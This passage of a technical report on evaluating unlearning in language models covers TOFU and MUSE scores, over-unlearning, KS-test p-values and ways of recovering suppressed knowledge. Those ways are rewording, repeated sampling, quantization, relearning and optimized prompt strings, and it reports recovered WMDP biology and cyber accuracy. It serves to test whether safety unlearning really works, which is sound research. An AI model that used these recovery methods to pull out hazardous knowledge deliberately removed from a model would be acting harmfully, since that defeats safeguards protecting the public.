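Published results cluster at zero. Turani and colleagues collected scores for five gradient-based methods on the books part of MUSE, all applied to Llama-2-7B. Every method scored 0.00 both on reproducing the text and on answering questions about it. The methods' utility scores ranged from 0.0 to 52.7, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model. Turani and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer write anything gets the same zero as one that has lost only its knowledge of the books.

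### Measuring distance from the retain-only score

Since zero is the wrong target, an evaluator can measure how far a score is from the retain-only value:

relative error = (score − retain-only score) / (retain-only score − untouched score)

The relative error is −1 for the untouched model and 0 for the retain-only model. A positive value means over-unlearning, whether the score rises or falls as the model forgets.

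Turani and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's 5% forget set show the effect of this. Their forgetting score combines several memorization metrics, and higher values mean more forgetting. The last column gives a classifier's average probability that an answer to a forget-set question is clean text. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent.

| Model | Forgetting score | Relative error | Model utility | Clean text |
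|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.99 | +0.61 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Gradient difference | 0.91 | +0.46 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | +0.04 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Retain-only | 0.65 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| WGA | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.52 | −0.23 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| RMU | 0.29 | −0.64 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Untouched | 0.09 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

If a higher forgetting score is treated as better, gradient ascent ranks first and RMU last. However, gradient ascent scores about as far above the retain-only model as RMU scores below it. SimNPO and WGA score closest to the retain-only model, although SimNPO has lost more than a third of its utility.

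GUARD-IT also overshoots on some tests. On the 1% forget set, the 1-billion-parameter model had a forgetting score of 0.68 with GUARD-IT, compared with 0.62 for the retain-only model. GUARD-IT ranked first when Turani and colleagues averaged forgetting with utility, scoring 0.64 to the retain-only model's 0.61. A ranking that lets a method beat the retain-only model rewards over-unlearning. On the news part of MUSE, GUARD-IT scored 0.7 on questions about the articles, while the retrained model scored 33.1.

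Over-unlearning also left a trace that an attacker could use. Before unlearning, membership-inference tests separated the forget set from unseen examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.00. With GUARD-IT on, four of the five tests fell to about 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected of a model that never saw the data. An attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the decision rule and get an AUC of about 0.75.

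Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) define the same target formally in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. Let r(z) be the ideal probability of a text z according to the retain data alone, and u(z) the probability that the unlearned model gives it. Their forget error is the average of |r(z) − u(z)| over texts like those in the forget set, so it counts probabilities that are too low as well as those that are too high. They note that nobody can compute this average for a large language model, because it covers too many possible texts.

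Even this definition barely changes when probabilities are near zero. If r(z) is 0.001, an over-unlearned model can be wrong by at most 0.001, whether it gives the text a probability of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁶. Block and colleagues pair it with a retain error, the average of ln(r/u) over texts drawn from the retain distribution. This retain error has no upper limit.

### Forget quality depends on the number of questions

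Forget quality already compares the unlearned model with a retain-only one, so over-unlearning can lower it. But it reports a p-value, which depends on the number of questions as well as on the distance between the two models. If each model has n truth ratios and the largest gap between their curves is D, then approximately

p ≈ 2 exp(−n D²)

For TOFU's three forget sets, this gives:

| Questions | p when D = 0.2 | Largest D that passes at 0.05 | Average D for independent samples from one distribution | Smallest possible p |
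|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.9 × 10⁻²³ |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.135 | 0.08 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 1.1 × 10⁻²³⁹ |

A model at a distance of 0.2 passes comfortably on the smallest set and fails badly on the other two. Turani and colleagues report a real case on Llama-3.2-1B, where a variant of RMU had a p-value of 0.003 on the 1% set and 3 × 10⁻¹³ on the 5% set. Working backwards from the exact test gives distances of 0.40 and 0.38, so the p-value fell by a factor of ten billion while the distance shrank slightly.

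This makes it risky to compare p-values across forget sets. Kim and colleagues report that NPO's average forget quality on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.81 on the 1% set to 0.24 on the 5% set and 0.00 on the 10% set, and they conclude that such methods do not scale to larger forget sets. They may be right, but the fall is no evidence that the method got worse, because a model that stayed at a distance of 0.15 throughout would have gone from 0.77 to 0.02 to 0.0002. Their own method kept an average p-value of 0.72 on the 10% set. That implies a distance of only about 0.05 and is much better evidence of a match than the method's 0.97 on the 1% set.

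The smallest possible p-value follows from counting. Put all 2n truth ratios in order. If both models had the same distribution, every way of choosing which n positions belong to the unlearned model would be equally likely, and there are (2n choose n) ways. D reaches its maximum of 1 only if one model's values all lie below the other's, which can happen in two ways. The smallest p-value is therefore

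p_min = 2 / (2n choose n)

For 200 questions this is 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹, the figure Turani and colleagues report for gradient ascent and both versions of gradient difference on Llama-3.2-1B. The truth ratios of these models no longer overlap with those of the retain-only model, so the score cannot show whether one of them is further from it than another.

The exponential formula is not useful at this extreme. With 200 questions and D = 1 it gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷, so papers that report such values should say which version of the test they used. With 40 questions the formula gives no value below about 10⁻¹⁷, so it cannot explain Cho and colleagues' value of about 10⁻³¹ either.

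### Why a high p-value on 40 questions is weak evidence

With 40 questions, D can only move in steps of 1/40. On the 1% forget set, Turani and colleagues' 15 gradient-based configurations for the 1-billion-parameter model share only four p-values, from 0.003 to 0.029. These correspond to D values of 16/40, 15/40, 14/40 and 13/40, and 12/40 would have passed. The RMU variant at 16/40 had forgotten almost nothing, with a forgetting score of 0.09 compared with 0.07 for the untouched model, yet it missed the pass mark by only four steps.

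GUARD-IT reached 0.77 on the same set, which corresponds to six fortieths, or 0.15. On 200 questions that distance would have failed.

A test this small also misses real differences. Suppose 60% of one model's truth ratios and 40% of the other's lie below some threshold, a true gap of 0.2. With 40 questions, the observed gap at that threshold reaches the failing value of 0.325 only about 15% of the time. Checking every threshold raises that rate somewhat, but most such models would still pass. With 400 questions, nearly all would fail.

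The test also assumes independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. A question whose wrong answers sound natural tends to have a high truth ratio in both models. The two sets of ratios are therefore more alike than independent samples would be, which raises the p-value.

With GUARD-IT on, the 8-billion-parameter model passed on the 1% set, with a p-value of 0.63. But in one of Turani and colleagues' sample answers, it still correctly said that Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

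A model can also pass the test with unreadable answers. GRUN-NPO, a method that trains a small edit to the model's activations and a gate that controls it, had a p-value of 0.58 on Llama-3.2-3B. Its utility was the same as the retain-only model's (0.67), and its forgetting score was close (0.64 compared with 0.62). But the classifier gave its answers to the forget set an average probability of 0.07 of being clean text, compared with 0.92 for the retain-only model's answers.

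### Replacing the p-value with a distance

Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), who extended TOFU with pictures of its invented authors in *CLEAR*, tested whether the p-value follows the amount of shared training data. They split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, the first on one part, the second on two, and so on up to the whole dataset. They then compared each model's truth ratios with those of the model trained on everything. Models that share more data should look more similar, but the p-value was the same for the models trained on 10% and 20% of the data, and it was out of order between 60% and 80%.

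They switched to the Jensen-Shannon distance, which did follow the share of data. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JS distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

where KL(P‖M) is the average of ln(P/M) over values drawn from P. The distance is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum when they do not overlap. Their version of forget quality is 1 minus this distance, and it has no built-in dependence on the number of questions.

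The experiment shows less about p-values than it seems to. With a fixed number of questions, a larger D always gives a smaller p, so if the p-values were out of order, the values of D were too, and reporting D would not have fixed the problem. The disorder may come from a weakness of D, which measures only the largest gap, or from chance, since each step had only one training run.

The new forget quality score also has a narrow usable range. A model with a 7-billion-parameter language component scored 0.85 out of 1 before any unlearning. DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, lowered a separate forgetting measure from 0.35 to 0.22, close to the retain-only value of 0.19. But its forget quality was 0.84, slightly worse than with no unlearning. The untouched 2-billion-parameter QwenVL2-2B scored 0.97, which left almost no room for improvement.

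Evaluators who want to keep the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can report D and the number of questions next to the p-value. Kim and colleagues give average p-values for RMU on Llama-3.2-1B of 0.09, 0.36 and 0.03 on the three forget sets, which suggests that it did best on the middle one and worst on the largest. The corresponding distances are roughly 0.28, 0.09 and 0.10. (The conversion is approximate because each p-value is an average over three runs.)

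Even D depends on sample size, since two small samples from the same distribution differ by chance. The average distances expected by chance are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.06, and compared with these, RMU's match on the 1% set was probably the poorest of the three. A better baseline is D between two retain-only models trained with different seeds, because both models answer the same questions.

### When model utility rises above the untouched model's

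TOFU's model utility has the opposite fault. It can rise after unlearning, which should at best leave it unchanged. On the 1% forget set, Turani and colleagues' untouched Llama-3.1-8B had a utility of 0.63 and the retain-only model 0.62. Utility was 0.69 after DPO and also after a variant of RMU. The standard errors over five seeds round to zero, so variation between seeds does not explain the increase. Neither method caused much forgetting, with forgetting scores of 0.08 and 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the untouched model.

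Because utility is a harmonic mean, raising one low number can increase it considerably. If eight of its nine numbers are 0.70 and the ninth is 0.35, utility is 0.63, and raising only the ninth to 0.60 brings it to 0.69. The gain may well come from the questions about real authors and world facts, which TOFU's fine-tuning does not teach. Similarly, when Dontsov and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-2-7B on the text of TOFU, the score on real-world questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61 while the retain-set score halved, from 0.26 to 0.13.

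In Turani and colleagues' tests, no method raised the utility of the 1- or 3-billion-parameter Llama models above that of the untouched models. However, a small model's utility can differ depending on whether its training data included the forget set. Qwen3.5-0.8B had a utility of 0.34 when trained on all of TOFU and 0.29 when trained without the 5% forget set, so a method that kept utility at 0.34 would look better than the retain-only model.

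A utility above both reference values needs explaining, and readers can usually find the source of the change in the nine separate numbers. Papers also use the name "model utility" for different measures. Kim and colleagues use it for average ROUGE-L recall on the questions that the model should still answer, so their 0.81 for a 1-billion-parameter model cannot be compared with Turani and colleagues' 0.60.

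### Finding the part of the curve that carries information

A single unlearned model does not show whether a score has saturated. The evaluator needs several, unlearned at different strengths:

1. Score the untouched model and at least two retain-only models with different training seeds. If the untouched model's score lies within the spread of the retain-only scores, choose another metric.
2. Unlearn at five or more strengths, some of them clearly too strong. With a gradient-based method, save a copy of the model after each pass over the data. With a method like GUARD-IT, vary the coefficient that sets its strength.
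3. Plot each score against strength, and draw horizontal lines at the untouched and retain-only values. Use loss instead of probability, and D as well as the p-value.
4. Discard the stretches where the curve is flat, and do not compare or rank models there.
5. Find the strength at which the curve comes closest to the retain-only line. Check that model with a second score and read some of its answers.

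Turani and colleagues varied GUARD-IT's coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 at different layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Utility stayed at 0.60 throughout, because the method rarely acts on questions outside the forget set, so utility alone gave no reason to limit the coefficient. The clean-text score was at least 0.80 at the best layers with a coefficient of 0.2, but at 0.3 and above it fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 in all of the first 12 layers.

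A curve that flattens at the retain-only line is harder to interpret, because the method may have succeeded or the score may be unable to move any further, as happened with ROUGE in the beekeeper example. Only a score that is still changing, such as loss, can distinguish the two cases.

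## When a low score hides knowledge that can be recovered

An unlearned model can score the same as a retain-only model and still have the forget-set knowledge in its weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in models that work as agents, notes that work on weight-editing methods uses only a model's output on held-out questions to judge whether knowledge remains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also finds that evaluations rely on proxy scores and do not verify removal.

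Four further checks can uncover suppressed knowledge. From least to most demanding, they are rewording the questions, sampling many answers, storing the weights less precisely and training the model again. A positive result from any of them is stronger evidence than a negative one, because a model that produces knowledge it could not have guessed or learned from the test still had that knowledge. If one check recovers nothing, another might still succeed.

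### Asking the question another way

Reading the model's answers is a useful start. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues asked an unlearned model which language one of TOFU's invented authors usually writes in. Unlearning had reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's answer still contained the word "English". This suggests that unlearning failed, although English is also the obvious guess. Only the retain-only model's answer to the same question could show whether the fact remained in the unlearned model.

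An evaluator can also reword the question, or put a few answered questions on another subject before it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested such changes on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both much larger than the small models this report covers. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, the second of which is based on gradient ascent, and chose settings that brought accuracy on the forget-set questions below 20%. They then tried plainer vocabulary, filler text, verse, translations and sets of five worked examples, and reported each model's best score.

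Some scores rose more than tenfold. After LLMU, Llama's score rose from 3.0% to 37.4% on WMDP biology and from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity. The starting scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often gave no answer, which counted as wrong.

Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions a model answered, which lets us calculate the share it answered. On biology, Llama treated with LLMU answered about 5% of the questions before the change and 77% after it, while its accuracy on those answers fell from 59% to 49%. Most of the tenfold rise therefore came from the model answering more questions. But 49% is still well above chance, which is the evidence that knowledge survived.

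For a fairer comparison, the fourth column below scores each unanswered question at 25%, the expected score from guessing. The last column shows how much of the original model's usable range this adjusted score recovers.

| WMDP biology | Unlearned | Best reworded | Adjusted for unanswered questions | Share of usable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% | 37.4% | 43.2% | 39% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 29.3% | 31.5% | 16% |
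| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% | 25.4% | 31.3% | 15% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% | 21.3% | 28.8% | 8% |

Picking the best of many tests also inflates the result. If a model guessed on 20 independent tests of 1,273 questions, its best score would average about 27%. Luck could explain nearly all of the 8% for RMU on Llama, but the 39% for LLMU is too large for that.

Rewording the questions can also fail to reveal knowledge that a model still has. After LLMU, Zephyr scored no higher than 14.3% on cybersecurity questions, however they were worded. But after further training on ordinary web text, it scored 41.8%, almost matching the original model's 42.0%.

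Qiu and colleagues describe studies in which unlearning in one language did not carry over to others, so translated questions are worth trying. But a small model may understand other languages too poorly to show what it knows, so the evaluator should first check that the model from before unlearning can answer the translated questions.

### Sampling many answers

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, but deployed models usually sample from their output probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that a model can pass a test that uses greedy decoding and still leak what it was meant to forget.

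Suppose that each sampled answer has a 2% chance of revealing a fact. The chance that at least one of 100 answers reveals it is

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87

A greedy test would never show the leak. A user who asked 100 times would see it 87% of the time.

Scholten and colleagues provide an upper limit on the leak rate. If S of n sampled answers leak, then with confidence 1 − α the true rate is no higher than the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. When no answer leaks, this simplifies to

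upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

If 100 sampled answers contain no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is 3.0% at 95% confidence. A model that leaks at that rate would have a 95% chance of leaking at least once in the next 100 answers, so 100 clean answers don't assure that the next 100 will be clean. To bring that chance below 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,800 samples per question with no leaks.

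They also give a version for graded scores such as ROUGE, but it is much looser. With 200 samples, the lowest upper limit it can place on the chance of a leak is 8.7%, compared with 1.5% for the yes-or-no version. For use during development, they suggest the average leak score plus two standard deviations. A model that leaks the full answer 2% of the time scores 0.30 on this measure, while a model that always leaks only 2% of the answer scores 0.02.

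Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what an average user would see after k attempts. They score each sampled answer from 0 to 1 and define

leak@k = expected value of the highest score among k answers

To estimate it, they draw n answers, with n larger than k. If a leak is simply present or absent and c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak. It varies less than the result from a single group of k, because it uses every answer.

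The estimate for one question is still very uncertain, so the score is usable only when averaged over many questions. If 4 of 200 answers leak, the estimated chance of a leak within 100 answers is 94%. But 4 in 200 is compatible with true leak rates from about 0.5% to 5%, which would mean a chance anywhere from 42% to 99%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question from versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on TOFU. They used a separate model to check whether each answer implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. Their own method, RULE, repeatedly samples from the model and adds the most revealing answers to the forget set.

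| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The researchers' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is too strong. The retain-only model, which never read about the authors in the test questions, also "leaks" on 62% of those questions when it has 128 attempts. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retain-only model at every number of attempts shown. RULE's score of 0.041 is a sign of over-unlearning, although the researchers present it as the best result.

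The comparison does show that NPO and gradient difference leave knowledge behind. With one sampled answer, NPO leaves 31% of the gap between the retain-only and untouched models, but with 128 answers it leaves 47%, so repeated sampling exposes knowledge that a single answer would mostly hide. Gradient difference leaves around 80% of the gap in both cases.

A model trained only on the retained data can still leak an answer by guessing it. On the news part of MUSE, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked which number would replace bus route 666. The retrained 7-billion-parameter model had not been trained on the article, but one of its 64 answers was the correct number, 669, which is a natural guess because it is close to 666.

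More samples don't always make the test better. In the beekeeper example, the unlearned model gives "beekeeper" a probability of 5% and the retain-only model gives it 1%. Over 40 attempts, their chances of producing the word at least once are 87% and 33%. Over 128 attempts, they are 99.9% and 72%, so the gap shrinks as the score starts to saturate. The evaluator should plot leakage against the number of attempts for both models.

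Sampling settings also affect the result. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p. With p at 0.2, the unlearned model in the beekeeper example would always write "teacher", because that word's probability of 0.30 already exceeds p. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' runs on TOFU, leakage grew with the number of answers when p was 1.0 but hardly grew when p was 0.2, even when they raised the temperature, which makes sampling more random.

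Repeated sampling works poorly with multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options will choose the right one at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. Free-text answers are more informative, provided that the retain-only model answers the same questions.

### Storing the weights less precisely

Quantization takes little compute because it needs no training, and Qiu and colleagues note that developers often compress models this way before deployment. It can undo unlearning that moved the weights only slightly. Suppose a 4-bit format stores 16 evenly spaced values from −0.5 to 0.5. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.21 to 0.22, both the old and new values round to 0.233. If this happens to enough weights, the quantized unlearned model behaves like the quantized original.

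Quantization rounds a model's weights, which adds no facts, so any knowledge that reappears afterward was there before. If none reappears, the knowledge may still be there, because unlearning may have moved the weights further than one rounding step. Quantization can also change a score by damaging the model, so the evaluator should quantize the unlearned, untouched and retain-only models in the same way and compare all three.

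### Training on some facts and testing others

Relearning takes the most resources of these checks and is the most likely to find suppressed knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test the model on facts left out of the retraining, so that the retraining doesn't teach it the answers.

One test uses independent facts, so knowing some does not help anyone guess the rest. Researchers apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on 628 of them, and test it on the other 157. If retraining makes the model generally willing to answer again, any suppressed facts among the 157 should return too, whereas a model that had lost them should keep guessing.

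Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B. Three of the datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of historical events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. For the fourth, they taught the model random birthdays for invented people. They unlearned with gradient difference, with RMU and by training on wrong answers, using settings that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on knowledge to be kept. The unlearning used plain text, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. They measured

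recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Most of the knowledge had been suppressed, not removed.

The formula does not correct for guessing, which matters a great deal for small models. A model that has lost all the tested knowledge still scores 25% by guessing. That counts as a recovery rate of 36% if the original model scored 70%, but 83% if it scored 30%, which looks like a failed removal. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies fixes this. With an original score of 70%, the correction lowers a recovery rate of 88% to 81%, so Deeb and Roger's conclusion would still hold.

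On the birthday dataset, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. (Roger's claim in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that no technique came close to halving the accuracy on any dataset does not fit the paper's birthday figures.) Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are shallow and easier to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result supports the concern that success at removing facts taught by fine-tuning may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

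Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge that was still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test may miss knowledge that a method has hidden separately for each fact, because recovering some facts would not help recover others. They also acknowledge that it needs independent facts, so it does not suit a skill such as programming. Some methods make a model harder to fine-tune, and Deeb and Roger overcame one of these only by searching more widely over training settings. A relearning test that used a single learning rate could have wrongly suggested that this method had removed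 the knowledge.

A reader of Roger's post raised a different objection. Even if everything about Harry Potter were removed with perfect precision, the rest of the model might still have a gap of exactly the right shape, so the model would quickly relearn the lost knowledge with a little training on the books. Roger replied that an attacker might also be able to exploit a gap that is easy to fill. The objection is somewhat plausible for a connected story, but not for random birthdays, because no gap in a model can specify a birth year that it has lost.

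### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

When the facts are not independent, the evaluator has to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge and compare how fast it and the unlearned model learn.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this comparison on models small enough to train from scratch. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Any score computed from the outputs would have indicated perfect unlearning.

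They next trained both models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the bilingual model had originally seen. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best performance at each point, as a determined attacker would. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster at every learning rate. A third model, trained from random weights to reproduce the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's speed therefore comes from its old weights rather than the copying procedure.

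The same thing happened with 300-million-parameter models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. These experiments are the best evidence here that no comparison of outputs can establish that knowledge has been removed from the weights, even if the forget quality or FADE values are perfect.

Ordinary unlearning did no better. One method that trains the model towards uniform predictions raised the Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38 while barely changing the English loss, but the model still relearned Korean quickly. When Lee and colleagues trained a new model from random weights on the unlearned model's outputs, the new model relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

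They also offer a useful scale for such results:

robustness = (P_method − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Here P is performance on the forget set after relearning. A value of 0 means the method gives no more protection than ordinary unlearning, and 1 means the model relearns no faster than one that never had the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues repeated the relearning tests on Gemma-2-2B with WMDP, using four seeds. They had no version of Gemma without the knowledge WMDP covers, so these tests can show that one method resists relearning better than another, but they can't show that either method removed the knowledge.

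### The objection that the tests teach the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that researchers have been too quick to declare unlearning a failure. They say that some tests put new information into the model, that results change with the type of task, and that many tests rely on spurious correlations between the training and test questions.

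For the last of these, they used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and so could not have known its invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about the others. Accuracy rose significantly, although the model had never seen the facts being tested. It may have picked up patterns common to the authors, or it may have learned to handle the question format. Either way, an evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could wrongly conclude that it had kept the knowledge.

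Feng and colleagues also show that an automated search can find a string of prompt text that improves answers to many questions. They calculate that a 100-token string has room for about 1,500 bits, and estimate that recording enough correct answers for 55% accuracy on WMDP biology would take about 1,430 bits. In a demonstration, such a string raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They had searched for it using a copy of the model trained on the test questions.

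This demonstration is less convincing than the one with Phi-1.5. The string had room for the answers, but that does not show that the search put them there. Nobody knows how much knowledge of biology the ordinary Llama model had, so the string could have brought out knowledge that a plain question did not. Running the same test on a model known to lack the knowledge would have settled the matter, as it does for relearning.

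Good evidence supports the criticism about tasks. When an optimized string was added to the questions, an unlearned Zephyr-7B scored 53.9% on WMDP biology if the evaluator compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 26.3% if the model had to write the answer. The two scores need separate baselines, because a model that guesses does not score 25% on free-text answers. Fine-tuning also restored accuracy much better when it was measured by answer letters than by the text of the options, especially after NPO. A test that measures the shortest prompt that produces the answer also ranked RMU and NPO differently depending on the format.

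Some evidence for suppression is hard to explain by re-teaching. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU rose from 29.9% to 62.4% on WMDP biology, close to the original model's 64.4%, after training on five examples from the retain set. Five examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Doshi and Stickland similarly recovered performance by training on general web text, though some of that text may have covered biology.

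The designs differ in how well they answer the three criticisms:

| Design | New information | Spurious correlations | Dependence on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning on the forget set, with no comparison model | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| Relearning beside a model that never had the knowledge (Lee and colleagues) | Answered, because both models get the same training | Answered in the same way | One type of score in each experiment |
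| Training on some facts and testing others (Deeb and Roger) | Answered if the facts are independent | Answered for random birthdays, assumed for the other datasets | Only multiple-choice tests |
| Training on general text (Doshi and Stickland) | Mostly answered | Partly answered | Only multiple-choice tests |
| Sampling beside a retain-only model (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | Answered, because there is no training | Answered by the comparison | Free text on TOFU and MUSE |
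| Searching for a prompt, with no comparison model | Not answered | Not answered | Results differ by format |

Deeb and Roger ran the control needed to answer Feng and colleagues' criticism, but only on the birthdays. They took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, retrained it on some of them, and got a best accuracy of 31.2% on the rest. This is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing to support their claim that the birthdays are independent of one another, because the margin of error was up to 5.5 points and they took the highest result over several learning rates and training lengths. The same retraining on TOFU would probably have failed this control.

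Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much information a test may add and report results in several formats. Both are easier with a small model. The evaluator can run every test on a retain-only model and treat that model's improvement as the amount of information the test adds.

### What changes in a small model

The comparison with a retain-only model is easier to set up at small scale but can be harder to interpret. If a model learned facts in a short fine-tuning run, a model that has never seen them will also learn them quickly. Five passes over TOFU's 400 forget-set questions, in batches of 32, take only 65 updates, so both models need to be tested every few updates from the start.

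The gap also needs its own margin of error. If both models score around 50% on n questions, then approximately

standard error of the gap = √(0.5 / n)

With the 157 questions that Deeb and Roger used for each test, the standard error of the gap between the two models' scores is 5.6 points, so a gap of less than 11 points could be due to chance. With 1,273 questions, the limit is about 4 points. These limits account only for chance in the choice of questions. The evaluator should also repeat the relearning of both models several times with different seeds, and should include several retain-only models, because one of them may happen to learn unusually fast.

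Slow relearning may also mean that unlearning damaged the model so badly that it now learns everything slowly. To check this, the evaluator can teach both models invented facts that neither has seen. If the unlearned model is just as slow to learn those, its slowness on the forget set is no evidence that the knowledge has gone.

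## Measuring the noise: questions, training runs and unlearning runs

If an evaluator repeats an unlearning experiment with new random seeds, the score changes, and another set of questions would change it again. A drop in the forget score is evidence of removal only if it is larger than these chance differences. They have five sources:

| Source of variation | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
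|---|---|---|
| The choice of questions | Standard error or bootstrap over the questions | Use more questions, or compare models on the same ones |
| The run that produced the starting model | Train several starting models with different seeds | Average over more starting models |
| The unlearning run | Unlearn the same starting model several times | Average over more unlearning runs |
| The sampling of answers | Let one model answer each question several times | Average over more answers, or score probabilities |
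| Hardware and software | Score one model again with another GPU or batch size | Compute in 32-bit precision |

A published error bar usually covers only one or two of these sources, so readers need to check which.

### The sample of questions

WMDP's 1,273 biology questions are a small part of what its writers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error estimates how far the score on one draw typically falls from the score on the whole pool:

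standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores on the n questions. If each answer is right or wrong and the accuracy is p, then s is √(p(1 − p)), which gives the chance-level formula used for WMDP above. For graded scores such as ROUGE, the evaluator should compute s from the scores, because the right-or-wrong formula tends to overstate the standard error. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

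This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a model may have lost more of its knowledge about one author than another. If questions come in groups of m and the scores within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). Even a correlation of 0.1 makes it 1.7 times as large for groups of 20. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 before.

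TOFU's 1% forget set covers only two authors, which is far too few to estimate how much scores vary between authors. This is a problem for any claim that the method would work on other authors, because that claim generalizes from a sample of two. A claim about only the question-answer pairs in the forget set has no sampling error, because the set contains every pair that the evaluator set out to remove.

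For scores that are not plain averages, such as TOFU's model utility or the share of the usable range removed, the evaluator can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw n questions at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the score on this new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% as the interval.

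If the questions come in groups, each draw should take whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to paraphrases by drawing each question with all its rewordings. For TOFU, the evaluator would draw authors, each with all the questions about them.

### Two models on the same questions

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. Comparing them question by question removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two unlearned models answer 400 four-choice questions (the numbers are made up):

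| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 96 | 40 | 136 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 244 | 264 |
| Total | 116 | 284 | 400 |

Model A scores 34% and model B scores 29%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.13.

McNemar's test uses only the 60 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like 60 tosses of a fair coin. Let b be the number that favour A and c the number that favour B. With the small correction for whole numbers that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) also uses, the statistic is

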